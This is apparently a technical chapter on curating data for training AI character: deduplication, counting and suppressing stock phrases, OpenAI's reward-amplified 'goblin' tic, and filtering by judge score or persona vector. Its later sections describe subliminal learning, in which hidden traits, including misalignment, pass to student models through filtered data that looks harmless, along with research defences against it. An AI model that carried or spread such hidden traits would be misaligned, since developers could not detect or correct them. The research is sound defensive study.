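The headings in the fine-tuned Llama and Apertus models' answers show how much of a source model's style a student can pick up from its data. However, data from an unrelated model should be less likely to carry hidden traits, because subliminal learning worked only between models with the same origin. Maiya and colleagues cite the subliminal-learning experiments as a reason to let the student write its own reflections, because they wanted its persona to carry over, but a shared origin can also help to spread the model's quirks.

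PersonaFactory used two models to write its answers, Gemma 4 31B and the smaller Ministral 3 14B. Doan and colleagues kept both for diversity, although automatic checks passed 89.2% of Gemma's conversations and only 68.0% of Ministral's. Ministral was also worse at rewriting user messages. Even without a persona, it added content to 8.9% of them, while Gemma added none. Gemma added content to 1.5% of messages when given the user's background. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore introduce many errors that have little to do with style.

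### Pairing each example with its opposite

Contrastive augmentation deliberately adds counterexamples to a model's habits, whereas general variety leaves their inclusion to chance. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) tested this on gender stereotypes. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" and had it write five new instructions from each. They repeated this with each new set of instructions, which produced 6,250 in the third generation.

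Changing the starting instructions had only a limited effect, because the model shifted the text back towards its own level of bias. Over the three generations, bias on an embedding-based measure rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when it started low and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when it started high.

The contrastive version paired each gendered instruction with one that swapped the genders, using examples such as a male nurse or a female engineer. As a control, Kattamuri and colleagues added the same number of neutral instructions instead. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a gender from each instruction's embedding. The bias score is the gap between the predicted probabilities of male and female.

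| Intended bias of the starting instructions | No control | Contrastive pairs | Neutral additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.424 | 0.005 | 0.424 |
| 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.124 |
| 0.6 | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.108 |

Neutral additions didn't help on average, so the benefit came from what the pairs contained, not the extra data. The headline figure, a 91% average reduction, is less reliable. It depends heavily on the first row, where there was the most bias to remove. With the most biased instructions the reduction was only 32%, and the average of the three percentages is 75%. Oddly, without any control, the score was highest for the least biased instructions. Since the pairs balance the genders by design, a measure of imbalance was bound to fall. The experiment also prompted one model repeatedly but never trained it on the results, so it doesn't show that pairs would stop a habit from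 growing across rounds of training.

In character training, a developer could pair examples that differ in the user's manner instead of in gender. A rude user and a polite one make the same request, and the assistant gives both the same honest assessment in the same friendly tone. Such pairs counter the mirroring that varied users can cause. The developer could also pair a message that calls for comfort with one that doesn't, such as a question about a tax form, so that the model learns when warmth is appropriate.

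Pairs that differ only in a stock phrase suit DPO particularly well. If both answers are equally warm and only the rejected one opens with "Let's sit with that for a moment", training should teach the model to drop the phrase with little change to its warmth. Ordinary DPO data separates the two less cleanly, because the warm answer is usually preferred even when it contains stock phrases. The model may still replace the phrase with a similar one that doesn't appear in any of the pairs.

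### The cost of checking varied data

Varied data can go wrong in more ways than uniform data. PersonaFactory's final check passed 78.9% of the 1.6 million conversations that reached it. It rejected the rest for faults such as the wrong language, ignored instructions, answers cut short, invented personal experience, incoherence and failure to address the request. At the pass rates of its two writing models, a developer would have to generate about 13,500 transcripts with Gemma or 17,600 with Ministral to get 12,000 that pass.

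The rewritten user messages need a separate check. A strict judge found that 74.0% of them made exactly the original request, while 18.5% added something. One rewrite turned a request for generic examples of decisions under time pressure into a question about asylum and immigration cases. A more lenient judge passed 91.5% of the messages that the strict one flagged, so the apparent quality of the data depends heavily on how the developer words the check. Two human annotators who labelled 100 messages also disagreed on some of them, with an agreement score of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

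A character pipeline also has to check whether the assistant stayed in character, and one average over the whole dataset isn't enough. If warmth averages 70 overall but only 55 with curt users, the model may learn to be cold to them. Scoring each kind of user, topic and source model separately would reveal this before training, but it requires scoring many more transcripts. Ten kinds of user, ten topics and three source models make 300 combinations, so even 20 transcripts from each would mean scoring 6,000.

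## Removing duplicates and overused phrases

Checking transcripts one at a time can miss a phrase that is harmless in one answer but tiresome in 400. Two standard methods remove redundant data by comparing answers with one another. One finds answers that share long stretches of wording, and the other finds answers that mean nearly the same thing. Both miss a phrase that recurs in otherwise different answers, so a developer also has to count phrases across the whole dataset.

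### Near-duplicate wording

The self-written stage of Open Character Training produces 1,000 biographies from a single request, so some may be close copies of others. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to measure how many words or word sequences two documents share and delete one if the overlap is too high. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the fraction of the two texts' combined word sequences that appear in both.

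Checking every pair among 12,000 transcripts takes about 72 million comparisons, and web datasets are far larger. An algorithm called MinHash avoids most of them. With settings chosen for illustration, it works like this:

1. Split each answer into overlapping sequences of three words.
2. Turn each sequence into a number with a hash function, which scrambles text in a repeatable way. Keep only the smallest number for each answer.
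3. Repeat with 100 different hash functions, so that each answer has a signature of 100 numbers.
4. Cut the signatures into 20 blocks of five numbers, and compare two answers only if at least one whole block matches.
5. For those pairs, take the fraction of matching numbers as an estimate of the Jaccard similarity. If it exceeds a threshold such as 0.8, keep only one of the two answers.

Every sequence in the two answers is equally likely to receive the smallest number overall. The answers' smallest numbers match only if that sequence appears in both, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity, J. The chance that a pair reaches step 5 is therefore

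1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

A pair with a similarity of 0.8 reaches it 99.96% of the time, while a pair with a similarity of 0.2 does so only 0.6% of the time.

The evidence for deduplication comes mostly from training on web text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), most developers of large models who described their data in enough detail were deduplicating it by then. That paper recommends deduplication even when it doesn't improve test scores, because it makes models less likely to leak their training data.

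Removing duplicates doesn't always improve scores. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on a deduplicated version of C4 had a higher test loss than models trained on the regular version. The test text also came from regular C4, which may have favoured the models trained on it.

These studies measured copying and prediction, not character. In a character dataset, deduplication mainly stops a biography that the model repeated 50 times from counting 50 times as much as one it wrote once. It also makes any verbal tic in that biography less common, but only by removing the extra copies.

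### Near-duplicate meaning

Two answers can give the same advice in different words. To find such pairs, a developer can use embeddings that reflect meaning instead of style. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two answers' embeddings is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The developer first sorts the answers into clusters, compares them only within each cluster, and keeps one answer from each pair whose similarity is above a threshold. No threshold suits every dataset, so the developer has to read some pairs above and below it.

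Removing near-duplicates can cut too much from a character dataset, because biographies of the same assistant are supposed to agree with one another. If 900 out of 1,000 biographies mention the same guiding principles, too few may remain for the model to learn those principles reliably.

Neither MinHash nor embedding comparison is likely to catch a repeated opening such as "Let's sit with that for a moment". If two 150-word answers on different subjects share only that opening, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.02, and MinHash would compare such a pair about 3 times in 100 million. Their embeddings will also differ, because embeddings mostly reflect the subject.

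| Pair of answers | Shared wording | Embeddings | Phrase counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy with a few words changed | Caught | Caught | Usually missed |
| The same advice in new words | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Different subjects, same stock opening | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the opening is common |

Lowering the thresholds would delete many answers that merely cover the same subject before it caught two that share only an opening. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes another rule from Lee and colleagues' work, which deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. That rule would miss a repeated seven-word phrase. Cutting the limit to seven words would catch it, but would also delete every ordinary seven-word phrase that two people happened to use.

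### Counting phrases against human writing

Lambert lists the removal of stock phrases such as "Certainly" among the normal steps of character training, but he adds that the public literature had barely explored such work by mid-2026. The most detailed public method comes from Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*. For each word or phrase p, they calculate

ratio(p) = frequency of p in model text / frequency of p in human text

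They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts. For comparison with human writing, they used general word frequencies, Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg. They removed very common words such as "the" before counting phrases. To stop the name of one story's main character from topping the list, they counted a pattern only if it appeared in answers to at least three prompts.

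Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, and some version of "heart hammered against ribs" about 1,200 times as often. Lists of overused words for 67 models also overlapped heavily. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models, so splitting the writing among several models would do little to reduce its overuse.

Readers may not notice a phrase even if a model uses it far more often than people do. If people use a word once in 10 million words and a model uses it once in 10,000, the ratio is 1,000, but the word appears in only about one in 67 of the model's 150-word answers. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" only 6.3 times as often as people did, but if 3% of human answers contained one, about 19% of the models' answers would. Developers should therefore check the share of answers that contain a pattern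 as well as the ratio.

The choice of human text also affects which phrases seem overused. Paech and colleagues point out that overused phrases in fiction differ from those in professional writing. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint that found early signs that models overuse the "not X, it's Y" figure in some genres and underuse it in others. For a warm assistant, the best comparison is probably human answers to the same prompts, written in character. Compared with forum posts, a warm assistant would seem to overuse "I'm sorry to hear that", even if it used the phrase as often as the developer wanted.

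Chance also produces false alarms. If people use a phrase in 0.4% of answers, a batch of 500 should contain it about twice. Six or more uses would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time, so a count that high looks suspicious when a developer checks only one phrase. But a developer who checks 10,000 phrases this common should expect about 170 false alarms. Counting the flagged phrases again in a fresh batch removes most of the false alarms.

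### Setting a cap

Once a developer has found a tic, it can cap the phrase at roughly the human rate instead of banning it. Suppose 400 of 10,000 samples contain a phrase and the target is 0.4%. If the developer deletes the excess samples, the dataset shrinks, so the number that may stay is

target × clean samples / (1 − target) = 0.004 × 9,600 / 0.996 = 38.6

Rounding down, the developer can keep 38 samples with the phrase and must delete the other 362, which leaves a rate of 38 in 9,638. If the developer rewrites the excess instead, the dataset stays at 10,000, so 40 samples can keep the phrase and 360 need rewriting.

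Deleting samples can also change the mix of subjects. If 300 of the 400 samples answer people in distress, deleting 362 at random removes about 272 of those answers. In a dataset with 2,000 such answers, that is 14% of the material that best teaches warmth. Removing only the phrase avoids this loss. The phrase should stay in the samples where it fits best, so that the model also learns when to use it.

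A cap applies to only one training set, so the developer has to count the phrase again every round. If the choice of prompts and the judge again make the phrase 2.25 times as common, as in the worked example of one round, a model that learned to use it 0.4% of the time will produce a dataset where it appears 0.9% of the time.

DPO can make an overused phrase more common even if the developer caps it in the chosen answers. This can happen when, for example, the phrase is in 0.4% of chosen answers but only 0.1% of rejected ones. The developer needs to make the two rates similar, or leave the phrase more common in the rejected answers to reduce its use.

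### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a verbal tic growing in a commercial assistant. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though neither word was yet common enough to alarm anyone.

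The creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

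The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without the creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. This kind of reward gap is the condition for growth that Shapira and colleagues derived.

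The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The absolute increase without the prompt may have been small, since the creatures were much rarer there.

OpenAI describes the rest of the process as a feedback loop, in which SFT on the model's own rewarded answers reinforces the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

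OpenAI made several changes:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026.
- It removed the reward that favoured creatures.
- It filtered training data that contained creature words.
- It added an instruction to Codex, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

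The post doesn't show how well filtering works. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the personality, but that change didn't involve retraining the model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. This is consistent with training data carrying a tic from one model to the next, but the reward may also have shaped GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI reported no results from a model trained after the fixes. Even those results wouldn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the model would also have been trained with a corrected reward.

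To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train the same model four ways, with and without the filter and with and without the faulty reward. The filter might have little effect while the faulty reward remained, since the model could relearn the words during reinforcement learning.

No published goblin counts for later models seem to exist. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, doesn't mention creatures, but it warns that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions. It suggests a prompt that tells the model to avoid "delve", "it's worth noting" and sentences of the form "This isn't about X. It's about Y." So OpenAI hasn't eliminated stock phrases in general, even if the goblins are gone.

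### Suppressing phrases in the model itself

Paech and colleagues stop a model from writing overused phrases, rather than filtering its text afterwards. They do this first while the model generates text and then through training.

Their Antislop Sampler checks the text after each token. When a complete banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, reduces that token's probability and draws again:

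new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here, s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times as likely as "mural". The sampler rules out "mural" as too improbable, so "tapestry" stays. With s = 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary writing but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

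A developer could use this sampler to write character data that rarely contain the known tics. But going back and redrawing slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. At 69%, a dataset would take about three times as long to write. Paech and colleagues consider these worst-case figures, and a developer with a dozen known tics should see a much smaller slowdown.

Their training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), makes the change permanent:

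1. The sampler records each place where the model was about to write a banned phrase.
2. The phrase's first token becomes the rejected choice, and several plausible alternatives become the chosen ones. In a fairy tale, "Elara" might lose to "Nadia", "Freya" and others.
3. Training raises the alternatives above the rejected token and penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary. Once an alternative leads by a set margin, the push in its favour stops.

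The default margin makes an alternative about seven times as probable as the rejected token. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off this limit, suppression rose from 85% to 98%, but the writing score fell from 68 to 20 out of 100 and the model began repeating single words.

They also trained Gemma 3 12B with DPO on the same pairs:

| Training | Banned patterns | Suppressed | Writing score | Variety of vocabulary |
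| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO on pairs that differ only in a stock phrase is therefore riskier than it seems. Unlike FTPO, it has no margin beyond which training stops penalizing the phrase. A stronger β setting kept quality loss below 1%, but suppression fell to about 75%. Removing a few phrases should also do less damage than removing thousands.

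After FTPO training with 2,000 banned patterns, Gemma's score for long stories fell from 51.3 to 47.5, and its MMLU score fell by three points. Neither drop appeared with 8,000 patterns, so they may be noise. FTPO damaged Llama 3.3 70B more easily, and a gentler version of the training suppressed only 66% of that model's banned phrases.

Language models scored the writing, and all of it was fiction. Paech and colleagues also didn't use the cleaned models to write training data for successors, so their results don't show whether the phrases would return over several rounds of training.

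### Substitutes, frogs and catchphrases

When a developer removes one phrase, the model may start to overuse another. The Antislop pipeline can count again after the first ban to catch new patterns.

Commercial models show signs of the same problem. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often. But its rate of describing what things are not was 12 times that of human writers. According to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*, Claude Opus 5.5 has largely replaced "it's not X, it's Y" with "it's more than an X, it's a Y". Druck says that as companies remove the most obvious tics, the total number stays roughly the same.

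Graphite had models rewrite 10,000 articles from summaries and compared the results with the originals, so its figures may not apply to chat. It also couldn't know which phrases each company had tried to remove. The findings are consistent with substitution but don't prove that filtering causes it. That cause is plausible, though, because a reward that favours whimsical metaphors will still favour some other creature after a filter removes only goblins. A developer should count the whole family of patterns before and after filtering, and look for the reward that produces them.

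Telling the writing model to avoid certain phrases takes less effort than filtering, but it also puts those phrases in the model's context. Paech and colleagues say such instructions have limited effect and may even backfire.

Word filters also remove legitimate uses. If OpenAI had filtered the word "frog" as it did "goblin", it would mostly have deleted good answers, perhaps about biology or garden ponds. Even "goblin" belongs in an answer about a fantasy game. Reading 50 random matches for each word would show whether to filter it everywhere, only in certain contexts or not at all.

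Phrases that belong to the character are harder to protect, because comparing a model with human writing flags whatever makes it sound unlike the average person, including some features the developer wanted. A sarcastic assistant may need its stock expressions of mock admiration, and OpenAI acknowledges that some people found the goblins delightful. Antislop includes a whitelist of strings to leave alone, and a developer could add a character's catchphrases to it.

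Exempting a catchphrase from the cap lets its use grow without limit, so a separate, higher cap is safer. To set that cap, the developer can remove the phrase from a batch of answers, change nothing else, and have the judge score both versions. If warmth falls from 70 to 69, the character doesn't depend on the phrase. A larger fall may mean that the phrase contributes to the character, or only that the judge has learned to treat it as a sign of warmth. People who compare the two versions without knowing which is which can help determine the cause.

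## Filtering and rewriting for style

An assistant can become too warm without repeating any phrase, so word and phrase filters would miss the change. To catch it, a developer has to normalise the style of whole answers. The developer can drop answers that score too high on a trait, have a model rewrite answers in a set style, or use the assistant's own activations to flag answers that would strengthen a trait.

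### Dropping answers above a trait score

A trait-score filter works like this:

1. The developer chooses a target level for the trait and a judge to score it.
2. The judge scores every answer in the new dataset from 0 to 100.
3. The developer drops the answers above a cut-off.
4. It trains the next model on the rest and scores that model's answers with the same judge.

Suppose the warmth scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, and each round of training adds 3 points. After the cut, the mean is

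new mean = mean − standard deviation × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (cut-off − mean)/standard deviation

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of answers that survive the cut.

| Cut-off | Answers discarded | Mean of the rest | Next model's mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 2.3% | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| 80 | 6.7% | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| 75 | 15.9% | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| 70 | 30.9% | 59.9 | 62.9 |

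Discarding answers that score above 80 removes the most effusive ones but lowers the mean score by only 1.4 points, less than half of what training adds back. The cutoff has to be 74.7 to offset the increase from training exactly, which discards one answer in six.

A fixed cut-off limits how warm the model gets, even if it is set too high. As the model gets warmer, the filter removes more of its answers for scoring above 80. If the standard deviation of each new model's answers is 10, warmth levels off at about 70. Dropping the warmest 6.7% of answers each round sets no such limit, because the cut-off rises with the model. Warmth then goes up by 1.6 points every round.

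The standard deviation may not stay at 10, though. After a cut at 74.7, the remaining answers have a standard deviation of 7.9. If the next model's answers have the same spread, the same cut lowers the mean by only 1.7 points in the next round, and warmth starts to rise again. The developer therefore has to recalculate the cut-off for each dataset.

Errors by the judge weaken the filter further. If half of the variance in the scores is random error, a cut that lowers the average score by 3 points lowers the average actual warmth by only 1.5 points, because the judge had overrated many of the discarded answers. Averaging several scores per answer reduces this error, provided the judge doesn't make the same mistake every time.

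A judge that reliably separates extremes may also be poor at separating 74 from 76. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, two people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of "evil" on 28 and 29 of 30 pairs, but each pair contrasted a score below 20 with one above 70. The noise that led Roe and colleagues to their 15-point bar also makes it hard to confirm that the filter has worked, so a developer trying to cancel a 3-point push needs more test questions and repeated runs.

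A single cut-off for the whole dataset can also remove warmth where it is most appropriate. If answers to people in distress score 75 on average, a cut-off at 75 discards about half of them but keeps most answers about spreadsheets. The developer can instead set a separate cut-off for each kind of prompt. It can also generate several answers per prompt and keep the one closest to the target for that kind of prompt, which preserves the mix of subjects.

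### Rewriting answers into a set style

Rewriting keeps the prompts that a filter would lose. In the example above, the answers that survive a cut at 74.7 average 62. If a model rewrites the warmest sixth so that they also average 62, the mean falls just as far and the dataset stays the same size. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes a style guide, such as "at most one expression of sympathy, and no closing question unless the answer depends on it".
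2. A rewriting model receives the user's message, the original answer and the guide, and changes the manner while preserving the meaning.
3. A second model compares each rewrite with the original, and the developer discards or repeats the ones that changed the meaning.
4. A judge scores the rewrites for the trait, and the developer counts their phrases to catch any new habits.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used a strict version of the third step. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything at or below 0.95. A second judge rescored the accepted paraphrases of neutral sentences and rejected only about 2%. But these were single sentences, and there are many more chances to lose a fact or a caveat when paraphrasing a complete answer.

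Replacing words and reordering sentences may not change the style enough. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested a defence that corrupts the style of a model's solutions so that other models learn less from them. The researchers then ran the solutions through DIPPER, a model that paraphrases whole paragraphs. Student models trained on the paraphrased text still did badly on school maths problems, so the harmful features had survived. In a character dataset, a light paraphrase might replace every word of a stock opening but keep the response's order of sympathy, contrast and closing question.

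The chosen style doesn't have to be neutral. Kutasov and colleagues describe Claude rewriting its own advice to follow the relevant section of the constitution. A developer who wants moderate warmth can ask the rewriting model for it and provide human-written examples that score near that target.

### Flagging answers by the model's activations

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes how to compute one:

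1. Write one instruction that asks for the trait and another that asks for its opposite or absence.
2. Have the model answer questions under each instruction, and sort the answers into those that show the trait and those that don't.
3. For each answer, average the activations at one layer over all of the answer's tokens.
4. Average these within each group and subtract the second group's average from the first.

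The resulting vector, v, can rank training examples in two ways. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, call the simpler one the vector filter. It takes the dot product of v with the example's average activation:

vector filter score = v · a(training answer)

The other, which comes from Chen and colleagues' paper, is the projection difference. It also subtracts what the model would have written for the same prompt:

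projection difference = v · [ a(training answer) − a(model's own answer) ]

The subtraction matters because a model changes little when trained on something it already does. If a model is already warm, a warm answer gets a high vector filter score but a projection difference near zero.

The projection difference therefore averages about zero, however strong the trait is, if the model being trained also wrote the answers under the same instructions and without selection. The measure is more useful when the developer restarts from the original model, because it then compares the new data with that model's answers. It will still flag intended warmth along with any excess, so for a wanted trait the developer needs an acceptable range, as with judge scores. For an unwanted trait such as sycophancy, the developer can remove the highest-ranked examples.

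Kowal and colleagues tested both measures on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths solutions. The researchers ranked the examples, removed some, retrained Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B and had a judge score the retrained model for evil and sycophancy. Both measures worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinions did. They were less reliable on the maths data, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

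The other methods in the comparison used influence functions, which estimate how each training example changes a model's weights and therefore its behaviour. These methods performed better on unfamiliar data but took about 1,160 seconds to rank 1,000 examples. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. At the vector filter's speed, ranking 12,000 examples of that length would take about 11 minutes.

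The vector filter also worked on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written chats. Training Qwen2 7B on the full dataset raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest produced the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. A filter can therefore discard most of a dataset without making the model less capable, though the test didn't measure character and the evil scores were low throughout.

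These comparisons don't show whether persona vectors work better than a judge, because Kowal and colleagues used their judge to score the retrained models, not to choose the training examples. *DataShield* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It ranked examples along a direction for complying with harmful requests. To save time, it used the activation at the end of the prompt in place of the model's own answer. The rankings correlated with GPT-4's scores in three models, which suggests that a judge would flag many of the same examples. Training Qwen2.5 7B on the 1,000 riskiest examples made it much easier to attack, while training on the 1,000 safest preserved its safety. To compare the filters for a particular character, a developer can remove equal numbers of answers with each filter, retrain and measure the trait.

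### Traits that pass through filtered data

Removing every visible sign of a trait may not stop a model from learning it. In the original experiment on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. According to Gisler and colleagues, the copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned models also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

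Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student starts from the teacher's original weights, one small enough training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem this way.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to the model's activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student with the same internal structure can best predict those numbers by learning the same shift. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher wrote, almost none of the preference reached the student. A different model represents the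 same trait differently, so it learns much less of the preference from the numbers.

This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Instructions to love raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs produced shifts that didn't affect the original model's preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main result but found large differences between models. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen2.5 7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. The researchers also trained a simple classifier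 to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a filter would have had very little to detect.

Because of subliminal learning, the average score of the filtered answers can be misleading. A developer might lower the data's warmth from 65 to 62 and still get a model warmer than 62, because the remaining answers carry traces of a warmer writer. It is better to measure the trait in the trained model. But subliminal learning alone shouldn't make a trait grow each round, since under the theorem the student moves towards the teacher, not past it.

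The experiments also differ from character training because they mostly concern favourite animals and cover one round. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them. Open Character Training also uses low-rank training, so the risk applies to its pipeline, but the risk may be smaller for a developer who trains all the weights.

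Two models don't always need to share a starting model for a trait to pass between them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered answers in an earlier version of that work still contained associations with the trait, so some of the transfer may not have been subliminal.

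Testing the student for one trait may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with different favourite colours wrote number sequences, and a student trained on its teacher's sequences sometimes shifted more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite. A developer who filters warm answers should also test for neighbouring traits, such as flattery.

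### Whether paraphrasing stops the transfer

If the hidden signal lies in the exact choice of words, changing the words might remove it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes supporting evidence that most of the transfer depends on a few divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect.

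Tests of paraphrasing give it some support. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found less transfer when the student's prompts paraphrased the teacher's. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried several ways of passing on a teacher's maths skill without its favourite animal. The best version of each method, including paraphrasing the training data, gave a better trade-off than ordinary training. But they single out only two methods as effective, neither of them paraphrasing: inoculation prompting, which adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples, and making more passes over fewer examples.

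Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrases can pass a trait to models trained on them. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then had it paraphrase ordinary sentences on other subjects. Students trained on the dolphin lover's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on neutral paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the effect for owls could have been chance. The dolphin preference spread almost as strongly when every sentence was an insult to dolphins.

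Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, also found that traits often survived paraphrasing. But they paraphrased only the prompts, so the teacher's answers, which the student learned to imitate, hadn't changed.

These results are compatible. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the model with the trait did the paraphrasing, so every rewrite was a fresh sample of its writing. The same would happen if a developer asked an overly warm model to tone down its own answers. A model with a different origin and without the trait would probably be a better rewriter, and it should rewrite the answers rather than the prompts. It may still leave some of the signal, especially if it keeps much of the original wording.

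Yanagisawa and colleagues got more consistent results by changing the training instead of the text. They penalised the student for departing from the original model's predictions, and gradually weakened the penalty during training. In the experiments with maths solutions, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal preference from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. It also let a model learn maths from French solutions while still answering English questions in English. In character training, the same penalty could therefore suppress a manner that the developer wants.

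Egan and colleagues propose a defence that, unlike most, doesn't require the developer to know which trait to look for. The teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the original model on each. The developer then looks for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy, since skills should vary between tasks but a hidden trait shouldn't. Exaggerating that change makes the trait obvious, and removing it suppresses the trait. The method worked for animal preferences in Qwen2.5 7B with almost no loss of skill. But an intended character would also appear in every dataset, so the method could remove the character along with the hidden trait.

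### What normalising style costs

Rewriting answers in a neutral style could remove the character that the training is meant to teach. This is the most serious drawback, though it rests on an argument rather than a measured result. Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing manner more than content. When they asked several of their Llama personas where to buy steroids, all of them declined to help, but the sarcastic one joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. Neutral rewrites of those answers would be several versions of the same refusal. A model trained on them could learn when to refuse but not how the character does it. To measure the loss, a developer could train one model on the original answers and another on neutral rewrites, then compare how much of the character each one shows.

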